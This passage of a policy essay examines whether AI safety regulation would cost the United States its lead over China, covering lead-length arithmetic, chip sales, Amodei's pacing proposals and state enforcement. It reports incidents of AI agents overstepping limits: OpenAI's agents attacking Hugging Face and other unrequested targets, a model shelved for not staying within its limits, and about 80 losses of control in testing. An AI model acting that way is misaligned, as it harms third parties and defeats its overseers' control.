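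The biggest gap in the Interim Measures is that they don't apply to a company that develops or uses AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could train a model that finds vulnerabilities in foreign banks and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and biological weapons, but it is official guidance that companies don't have to follow. A January 2026 change to the Cybersecurity Law calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but doesn't give developers a specific duty to manage catastrophic ones.

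Chinese developers also publish little about these risks, as Anthropic's count of their safety evaluations showed. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to test their models and set up safety teams. At a summit in Seoul that year, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it missed the deadline. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, went further in July 2025 by publishing a framework with danger thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, along with tests of existing models. DeepSeek also included safety tests in its paper in the journal Nature that September, and warned that further training could remove the model's protections.

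The second premise is therefore true in the sense the argument needs. If Congress required developers to guard against catastrophic risk, no current Chinese law would require the same of DeepSeek or Moonshot. But Chinese companies already face burdens like filing requirements and political censorship that American companies don't, so an American rule wouldn't leave American companies regulated and their Chinese competitors unregulated.

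Chinese policy could also change. On 13 September the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, warned that some countries and organisations could now use AI to find software vulnerabilities on a large scale, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was mostly worried about foreign AI in hostile hands, and that worry could justify racing as much as regulating. In November Bessent said that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither measure obliges China to slow down, but they could make it easier to agree on one that does, because each side would know more about what the other can test.

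### What losing would mean

On The Hugh Hewitt Show, Sacks agreed with the host that the AI race has a prize for first place but none for second. If so, even a small risk of coming second could outweigh large benefits from regulation. Their claim is much more plausible for some kinds of competition than for others.

In most military uses, a lead of a few months in AI models makes little difference. An air force takes years to buy a drone, test it and train people to use it, so the side with the slightly older model can still have the better drones. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes this as China's strategy, saying that Chinese leaders accept that their models may be a year or two behind and hope to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. Cyberattacks are an exception, because a new model can start looking for vulnerabilities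 on the day it is finished. A lead of six months could decide whether defenders repair a power grid's software before an attacker finds the flaw.

A short lead doesn't decide who wins the market either. Developers use a platform called OpenRouter to send requests to many different models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Chinese share of the whole market is probably lower. But customers chose these models even though they were behind the best American ones, because they were cheap and could run on the customers' own hardware.

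Technical standards tend to follow use because engineers build around the systems they already have. Singapore's national model, for example, now builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Bessent claims that the US lead benefits safety standards more directly, saying in May that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He may be partly right, but Chen's essay suggests that Beijing also has its own reasons to talk.

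The best argument that a lead could be decisive is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose an American developer's AI doubles the speed of its research, and a Chinese rival gets an equally good AI six months later. In those six months the American company makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability is twice as large as before. The rival can then work at double speed too, so it still needs only six months to make the same progress. A short lead in time can therefore become a large lead in capability, but it becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the rival from following, for example by disabling its data centres. During this period of faster research, developers would also have the least time to notice that a model had escaped their control.

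The fourth premise has a gap even if losing would be worse than any accident, because it ignores how much a rule changes the chance of each. Call the harm from losing the lead *H* and the harm from an AI catastrophe *C*. A rule that raises the chance of losing by *q* and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *c* is worth having if

*c* × *C* > *q* × *H*.

If losing is twice as bad as a catastrophe, a rule that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points is still worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of losing by less than 1 point. Bessent's warnings are almost entirely about how bad losing would be (*H*). Sacks's remark that every month counts does address the added chance of losing (*q*), though he doesn't estimate it.

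### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts national security as the goal but argues that the sacrifice doesn't achieve it, because each country drops its rules for fear of the others and they all end up less safe.

Abiri first argues that speed cannot secure a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment. He attributes this to falling training costs, published research, and researchers who carry their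 knowledge between employers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small percentage gap can still mean a lag of several months. The United States can also stay ahead even if no single advantage lasts, because by the time a Chinese developer has matched last spring's American model, an American company may have a better one.

Abiri also claims that good regulation needn't slow companies down. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision, in what he calls a regulatory sandbox, got authorised 40 percent faster than usual. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. But both examples compare one kind of regulation with another, and a drug company that waits ten months still waits longer than one that needs no approval. They do show that the design of a review greatly affects how long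 it takes, and that Congress could make an AI regulator much faster by giving it enough staff and fixed deadlines.

His last claim is that racing without safeguards creates the dangers it is supposed to prevent. To the argument that democracies must build the most powerful AI first so that it reflects their values, he replies that a careless winner would soon lose control of its model, because rivals could steal or copy the weights and remove the safeguards. One of his examples is Meta's Llama, whose weights leaked in 2023. Meta had already been sending those weights to outside researchers, so the leak is weak evidence about how secure weights are when a company keeps them on its own servers. But China's intelligence services might be able to steal those too.

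Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority were decisive. The best reply builds on that concession by arguing that even a short lead can be valuable. Six months may be enough to repair the most important software, and may be worth much more if AI speeds up research. The rapid spread of capabilities also weakens the case for acting alone, because an American rule controls a capability only until a Chinese model has it too. Abiri wants international coordination as well as domestic rules, but coordination requires Chinese restraint, which his opponents don't expect.

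This answer is a good reason to want a lead, but it justifies opposing only the rules that would shorten that lead, and some rules could lengthen it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, and Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. If a duty to guard weights delays a developer by a week but prevents a theft that would have erased the entire US lead, Sacks should support it.

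### Selling chips to China

Scott Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules of inconsistency because they say the United States must not lose any ground to China but also want to sell China the chips it needs to catch up. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that large chip sales would cut America's compute advantage over China from between 10-to-1 and 30-to-1 to about 2-to-1. Alexander thinks the safety rules under discussion would add only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model.

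Sacks is his main example. In July, Sacks told Axios that a "pro-export" approach would win the race. By then the administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies. Sacks denies that he is soft on China and calls himself "a China hawk", according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

Defenders of chip sales reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, they will write their software for Nvidia's chips and have less reason to buy from Huawei. Huawei will then have less money to improve its chips, and Nvidia will have more. On this view, chip sales shorten America's lead now but lengthen it later, while a safety rule only shortens it. Someone who believes this can consistently oppose safety rules and support chip sales.

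Alexander doubts that selling American chips to China would hold back its chip industry. He thinks China has repeatedly taken in foreign technology and then made its own version, and that its government can keep paying for domestic chips even if cheaper American ones are available. Later events partly support him. After Washington allowed limited sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, to push them towards domestic chips (Graylin and Rosenwasser). Beijing apparently agreed that imports would hurt its chip industry, as the strategy assumes, but it also showed that it could defeat the strategy by refusing the chips.

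Alexander also reports an argument that chip limits help China by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. He asks people who make it whether America should adopt safety rules a hundred times stricter, since those would make chips scarcer for American engineers too. They don't accept the conclusion, and he suspects they don't believe their own argument.

The charge of inconsistency is strongest on timing. Chinese dependence on American chips would benefit the United States over many years, if at all, while the extra computing power would help Chinese developers within months. Anyone who counts each month of delay against a safety rule should also count each month Chinese developers gain against a chip sale. Sacks could answer this by showing that sales delay Huawei by more than they speed up DeepSeek, but he would need an estimate, and opponents of safety rules rarely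 offer one.

The charge applies less well to other advocates. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a House committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important". When reporters asked him in May about H200 sales to China, he mentioned only "a lot of back and forth". Koonin wants the United States to keep its lead but doesn't propose selling chips to China.

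Amodei combines chip limits with safety rules, which is consistent. The chip limits may preserve the lead that lets the United States regulate without falling behind, but they may also make China less willing to adopt similar rules. Beijing dismissed his September essay as fearmongering, and a state newspaper called it a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute (KNBA).

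### Rules on building models and rules on using them

The rivalry argument is more convincing against rules on using AI than against rules on building it. Suppose that a safety rule costs each of five frontier developers $50 million a year, or $250 million in total. A rule requiring a $5,000 assessment from each of 500,000 businesses that use AI would cost $2.5 billion. It may do more harm, which nobody can measure, by leading clinics and small manufacturers to decide that AI isn't worth the legal trouble. America would then have the better models while China used its slightly worse ones in more places, which Alexander thinks is China's aim.

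Banking offers some evidence that such rules burden small firms most. Abiri acknowledges that after Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010, 90 percent of small banks in one survey reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain loans. China's AI rules also apply mostly to services offered to the public, so the Chinese government has accepted some of this burden even though it hopes to win in AI.

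Advocates of the rivalry argument often cite the burden of rules on uses of AI as a reason to reject rules on frontier development. In January 2026 Sacks worried that 1,200 different state AI laws could make the US lose the race, according to Fortune (2026). But most state AI bills never become law, and few of them concern frontier development. A company that struggles with fifty different rules on hiring software has a reasonable complaint, but repealing SB 53 wouldn't help it, because that law covers frontier developers.

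Koonin takes the opposite position, accepting rules on use and doubting rules on development. But he is mostly concerned with whether a rule can work, and Alexander with how much it costs. For example, a duty on every hospital in Colorado can be easy to enforce and still expensive.

A rule on building models can also affect many organizations it doesn't cover. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed letting the government block the release of any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, Axios reports. Only a handful of developers would have to submit models for testing, but every hospital and factory that wanted a new model would have to wait for the results.

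## How much regulation a lead over China can absorb

People who say that AI regulation would make America lose its lead rarely estimate how many months a particular rule would take off that lead. Scott Alexander tried to estimate this in November 2025 and concluded that the safety rules then under discussion would barely shorten the lead.

### From ten times China's compute to 9.8 times

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* bases its estimate of testing costs on METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Alexander guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a company that has to pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from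 complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He adds "maybe another 1%" for third-party audits and checks on where chips are, the rules that safety advocates would probably ask for next.

If the United States has ten times China's compute and training becomes 2 percent more expensive, the effective advantage is

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

Alexander thinks a tenfold compute advantage gives the US a lead of one to two years over China. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, a drop in the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens the lead by three to six days.

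Nearly all of Alexander's inputs are guesses. The first 1 percent comes from conversations with people he doesn't name, the second has no source, and the training cost was a forecast for an unreleased model. But the inputs would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Alexander considers the case where he is off by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Training would then cost twice as much, and the advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold, which on his scale shortens the lead by three and a half to seven months. He accepts that this could decide a close race. The large chip sales he opposes would cut the advantage from tenfold to about twofold, shortening the lead by eight to 17 months.

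The essayist Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but not his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that the biggest burdens of regulation never show up as compute. Alexander's calculation works only if testers can do their job without slowing anyone else down, and Krishnan doubts any organisation works like that. Facebook's legal department, for example, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but he thinks it burdens the business by far more than 2.5 percent. He also suspects the ambitious 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire don't want more compliance work. And he expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

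Krishnan doesn't measure these costs either. He doesn't estimate how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he concedes that the company presumably finds them worth having. One commenter disputes the point about hiring, because the AI researchers he knows mostly want to build the technology with some care, and many have gone to Anthropic. Alexander's 1 percent already includes an allowance for complexity and delay, so the disagreement is about whether that allowance is big enough.

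Krishnan is right, however, that expressing a rule's burden as a percentage of training costs can hide the main problem, which is delay. A $25 million test that holds up a model for a month causes a delay at least five times as long as the three to six days above. He doesn't oppose all safety rules, and he thinks sensible safety work can help in the futures he considers most likely. He mainly asks people to specify which rule they mean and what future they expect, because a small delay matters much more if AI is about to start improving itself.

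### A lead measured in months

A rule can delay a developer once or slow it down permanently. A one-month delay cuts a 4-month lead to 3 months. If a rule instead slows American progress by a fraction *s* while Chinese developers keep their pace, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* ÷ *s* months.

| Lead at the start | Lead after a single one-month delay | Time until the lead is gone if progress is 10% slower | The same, if progress is 25% slower |
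| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 3 months | 40 months | 16 months |
| 6.5 months (today's estimate) | 5.5 months | 65 months | 26 months |
| 18 months | 17 months | 180 months | 72 months |

A required safety test can reduce a lead once or keep reducing it, depending on whether engineers can work on the next model during the test. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and the law requires a month of testing. If work can continue, every release comes a month late, but the lead shrinks by only one month in total. If engineers have to wait for the result, each model takes seven months instead of six. Progress then slows by a seventh, and a lead of six and a half months disappears in a little under four years. Congress could therefore preserve more of the lead by letting work continue during a test than by making the test cheaper.

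The longest periods in the table aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how fast either country will advance over 15 years. China might speed up, and Krishnan points out that the Communist Party has often redirected huge amounts of money when it saw a strategic opportunity. Qian doubts that this would help much during an American slowdown, because Chinese developers mainly lack advanced chips, and neither cheap electricity nor returning researchers can replace those. Chinese developers also have less money of their own. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

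### If Chinese developers slow down too

The table also assumes that Chinese developers would keep going at the same speed whatever American companies did, but they might slow down too if they learn a lot from American models. Let *f* be the share of the American slowdown that Chinese developers match. The lead then lasts

*L* ÷ (*s* × (1 − *f*)).

If Chinese developers slow down half as much as American developers (*f* = 0.5), every period in the last two columns doubles. If both slow down equally, the lead never runs out.

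ChinaTalk gives some evidence that *f* is well above zero. It cites the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the roughly 16-fold American advantage in compute should by itself put the top American labs 13 months ahead. The institute also estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of that lead through distillation. The evidence for this is scarce, and includes DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, so the true share could be quite different.

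How much American regulation would slow Chinese developers depends on the type of rule. If a law made American companies delay each new model's release by six months, they could keep developing better models internally, while Chinese labs would go six months without new American models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the real gap would probably stay the same and might even widen, although the public models would look closer together.

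A limit on compute would shorten the lead more because it slows development itself. If a 16-fold compute advantage, which is four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Halving American labs' compute would therefore cut the lead expected from compute alone from 13 months to just under ten. If Chinese labs still made up half of that lead by copying, the actual lead would fall from six and a half months to about five.

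Copying is much more useful for catching up than for overtaking. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese labs could probably close most of the gap with the models and methods already available to them. They would then have to find further improvements themselves, with far fewer chips for experiments.

American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning and detecting extraction attempts have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around this. If the measures work, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay would shrink that larger lead by closer to a full month.

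### The pauses of 2026

American developers delayed important work several times in 2026, though no law required them to.

| Company | What it delayed | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some riskier training tasks and outside cyber tests | Several weeks in the summer |
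| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August holds, which followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's summer pauses. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

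Anthropic's November delay was meant to give the company time to protect its weights better and make its models more reliable, and it moved more than 100 technical employees to this work. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic may extend the delay in January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

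These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work for weeks and stay near the front. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its longer August hold ended. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September but had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic's best model led the Intelligence Index in late November, after its pretraining delay had begun.

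Voluntary pauses are weaker evidence about delays that a law would require. The companies chose what to stop and when to resume, and nobody has published a measurement of how much progress they lost. A regulator might take longer to be satisfied. More importantly, a law would stop every American developer at once. When Anthropic delayed its next model, Google was still releasing new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A six-week pause at one company may therefore not reduce the American lead, while a six-week legal halt for all of them could cut it from six and a half months to about five.

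A developer might also make up the lost time. METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If Anthropic now advances twice as fast as a Chinese rival, it would make up a six-week delay in the next six weeks. At that speed, the company would also have less time to notice a dangerous model, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down.

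### Amodei's plan to spend the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He says he wrote it in September because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

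Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are capable enough to study. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used the time to make their models safer.

An Anthropic co-founder has proposed a plan with three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace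 AI development* quotes him as saying that he would start with voluntary standards because passing laws takes time.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because slowing further would let Chinese projects overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks tighter limits on chips, smuggling, remote access and theft could widen it over three to five years.

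Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the US lead over China is about six and a half months. Using all of it would still fall about half a year short of even one extra year. Anthropic hopes that better controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but an extra year or two would use up most or all of that. Amodei's plan therefore works only if the lead grows a lot, or if Chinese developers slow down too, either by agreement or because they have less to copy.

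On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, which Diario TI describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
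- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety.

These duties are much heavier than SB 53's, and they would also cover models that developers never release. Amodei still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

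The waiting period sets a company back by less than its full length, because engineers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20 percent faster. Work that takes 90 days with the old model would take 75 with the new one, so the company loses 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 45 days. The delay is therefore longest when AI speeds up research the most, which is also when Amodei thinks people most need time to study a model before it builds another. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei admits is much shorter than he wants the law to require.

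Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have enough force. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy for its actual decisions. A company could treat a legally required risk assessment the same way. A regulator that can block a training run would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, but only if it can judge the risks itself.

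It is also unclear how hard the industry will push for such a law. Diario TI cites a TechCrunch report that in October Anthropic had drafted a bill to override state laws, but the November essay says states should be free to go further in most areas. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI published a rival proposal for companies to agree on standards among themselves, with no specific role for the government. Such an agreement would slow American developers only as long as all of them chose to keep it.

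### China's response

The most important objection to Amodei's plan, as far as the lead is concerned, is that holding China back may make it less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that Amodei wanted to use "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance.

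Some Chinese researchers reacted even more strongly. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who wrote that he had stayed at the company because he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He added that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models anyway. Bessent makes much the same argument against slowing down in America. Liu was writing for himself, and his post doesn't show what the Chinese government would accept, but many Chinese readers agreed with him.

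In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objects to Amodei's language more than to his support for export controls. He cites a study suggesting that calling the other side an enemy makes people less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study is only indirect evidence because it concerned the public, not the leaders who would negotiate. Falcucci suggests emphasising what both countries could lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in nuclear weapons talks.

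A large lead could also be dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Washington could see a lead as a safety margin while Beijing sees it as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it expected American companies to gain a lasting advantage. A milder form of retaliation would be to restrict exports of the rare earths that American drones and missiles need. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this as the main limit on American pressure.

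But chip controls have not prevented all cooperation, since the two governments agreed on their incident-reporting channel while American export controls on the most advanced chips remained in force. The channel requires little of either side, while a joint slowdown would require each to trust that the other wasn't secretly continuing. Kumari reports that Amodei would accept an agreement to slow down only if the two sides could verify it, or if its terms were so limited that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. He therefore expects narrow agreements first, such as bans on particular dangerous uses.

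Suppose American progress slows by 10 percent in the model above. If containment doubled the lead to 13 months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would last 130 months. It would last just as long if it stayed at six and a half months but Chinese developers slowed down half as much as American ones. Widening the lead and persuading China to slow down can therefore be equally valuable, and a policy that achieves one by giving up the other may gain nothing.

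### Why both arguments depend on the lead

American law covers every developer with a new capability only while the United States leads China. The length of that lead also affects how much regulation the United States can impose without losing it. A three-month safety delay uses up a sixth of an 18-month lead but three-quarters of a 4-month one.

The longer the American lead over China, the stronger the case for American regulation. Anyone who believes that Congress can bind the whole frontier for years has to believe in a long lead, which is also a good answer to the fear that regulation will let China win. If the lead is so short that every month counts, new capabilities should also spread quickly beyond the reach of American law. Advocates of strict rules who accept that the lead is short therefore need something besides American law, such as an agreement with China.

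Regulation can also reduce its own reach by slowing the developers it binds. If a safety rule delays American developers by three months and Chinese developers keep their pace, a lead of six and a half months falls to three and a half. US law would then cover every developer with the next dangerous capability for only three and a half months.

Copying weakens the connection between the two arguments. If the lead is short mainly because Chinese developers copy American models, an American slowdown would also slow them somewhat, so the lead could survive more regulation than its length suggests. But it would still be short, and American law would still cover each new capability for only a few months.

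Officials would also have to decide how large a lead is enough. When Qian asked people in Washington, none had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. If the lead officials consider necessary grows with the actual one, no lead will be large enough for them to accept a slowdown.

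## Whether a few firms in one country are easier to govern

A government can have full legal authority over a company and still fail to control it, for example because the government has too few inspectors or doesn't want to act. If fifty medium-sized companies in twenty countries were building frontier AI, no single government could bind them all. But none of those companies would be as rich as OpenAI, or as important to its own government as OpenAI is to the US government.

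### Five companies and one government

A few companies are easier to inspect than many. An agency with 200 inspectors can send 40 to each of five developers, but only four to each of fifty. A plaintiff can also sue five companies in a single case. On 12 November 2026, several nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze advanced AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The suit may well fail, but if it succeeded, one judge's order would cover all the leading American developers.

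A rule that covers every main competitor also puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others, whereas a lawsuit against one company can. When California sued OpenAI in November, OpenAI's spokesman objected that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had found.

Concentration also makes the state depend on the companies. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A governor considering a strict law has to think about what would happen to the budget if those two companies did badly. This dependence did not stop the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from suing OpenAI.

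Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models, but its recent history shows how close a government can get to a company it is supposed to police. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed it to.

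The other danger is that one government's decision determines whether any developer faces strict rules. Suppose each government with frontier developers has a 40 percent chance of regulating them strictly. If all the developers are in one country, strict rules have a 40 percent chance of covering all of them and a 60 percent chance of covering none. If half are in a second country that decides independently, the chance of full coverage falls to 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). But the chance of no coverage also falls, to 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), and the remaining 48 percent is the chance that the rules cover half.

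On average, strict rules cover 40 percent of developers whether they are concentrated in one country or spread across several, so concentration makes no difference if each regulated developer adds equally to safety. Concentration is better if a single unregulated developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and worse if regulating half of the developers brings most of the benefit, for example because they find dangers and warn the others. Real governments watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent.

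### Fines and revenue

OpenAI's chief financial officer said its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to bring in the amount of each maximum penalty. Press reports have since put OpenAI's revenue at more than twice as much, which would cut these times by more than half.

| Law | Largest penalty | Time to earn it |
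| --- | --- | --- |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 4 seconds |
| Florida's consumer protection law | $10,000 per violation | 16 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 79 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $90 million for one violation lasting 90 days | 39 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, suspension order | $900 million for defying it for 90 days | 16 days |

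The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so the largest fines in the table don't exist yet.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine is larger than what the company gains by breaking the law. Suppose a new model would raise a $20 billion company's annual revenue by a tenth. Releasing it a month early would bring in about $167 million. A single $1 million fine under SB 53 wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, one ordinary violation would cost $30 million over the month, which is still too little, but defying a suspension order would cost $300 million, which is enough. If the company earned $60 billion a year, the early release would bring in $500 million, and the threat of prison would be the only remaining deterrent.

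Small fines can add up if a court counts enough violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading people about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted roughly 240,000 violations, treating brochures and other communications as separate violations, and fined the company $1,250 for each. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the same law, the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted only the 80 or so times that OpenAI says it lost control of its agents during testing, the penalty would be about $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit. The penalty would be far higher if the court counted every misleading assurance that reached a Californian, but probably few people read a company's statements about how it tests its models.

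The suit could matter more for the changes it forces OpenAI to make. California wants a court to order the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A company that disobeys a court order risks escalating fines for contempt, and its managers can go to jail.

### Who has enforced anything

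Bonta's suit is the most important enforcement action so far over how a company develops frontier models. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and that the testing is a public nuisance, a claim that usually concerns things like pollution. The laws behind both claims are much older than SB 53, and news reports of the complaint mention no separate claim under it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

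Other states have mostly acted over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026 (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The same month, 42 states jointly demanded records from OpenAI about advertising, health data and the treatment of minors (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). By November at least eight states were suing the company. Alabama's attorney general, a Republican, also subpoenaed it over the attack on Hugging Face (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

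Even a few companies can have many regulators. Dozens of state officials are pursuing the same company under general consumer laws, and each has to learn how frontier AI works. But it is harder for a company to win over all of them than a single regulator. OpenAI could persuade the federal government to leave it alone and still face legal action from California.

The officials depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

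An agency with full access to the records might still struggle to examine them. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its own models search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, a year's search would cost over $180 million. The table compares this with the approximate size of some agencies that deal with AI companies.

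| Body | Approximate size | Main power over frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Department of Justice | Over $1 billion a year, very little of it for AI | Enforces SB 53 and consumer law |
| Federal Trade Commission | $425 million and 1,300 staff (2024) | Acts against deception and unfair practices |
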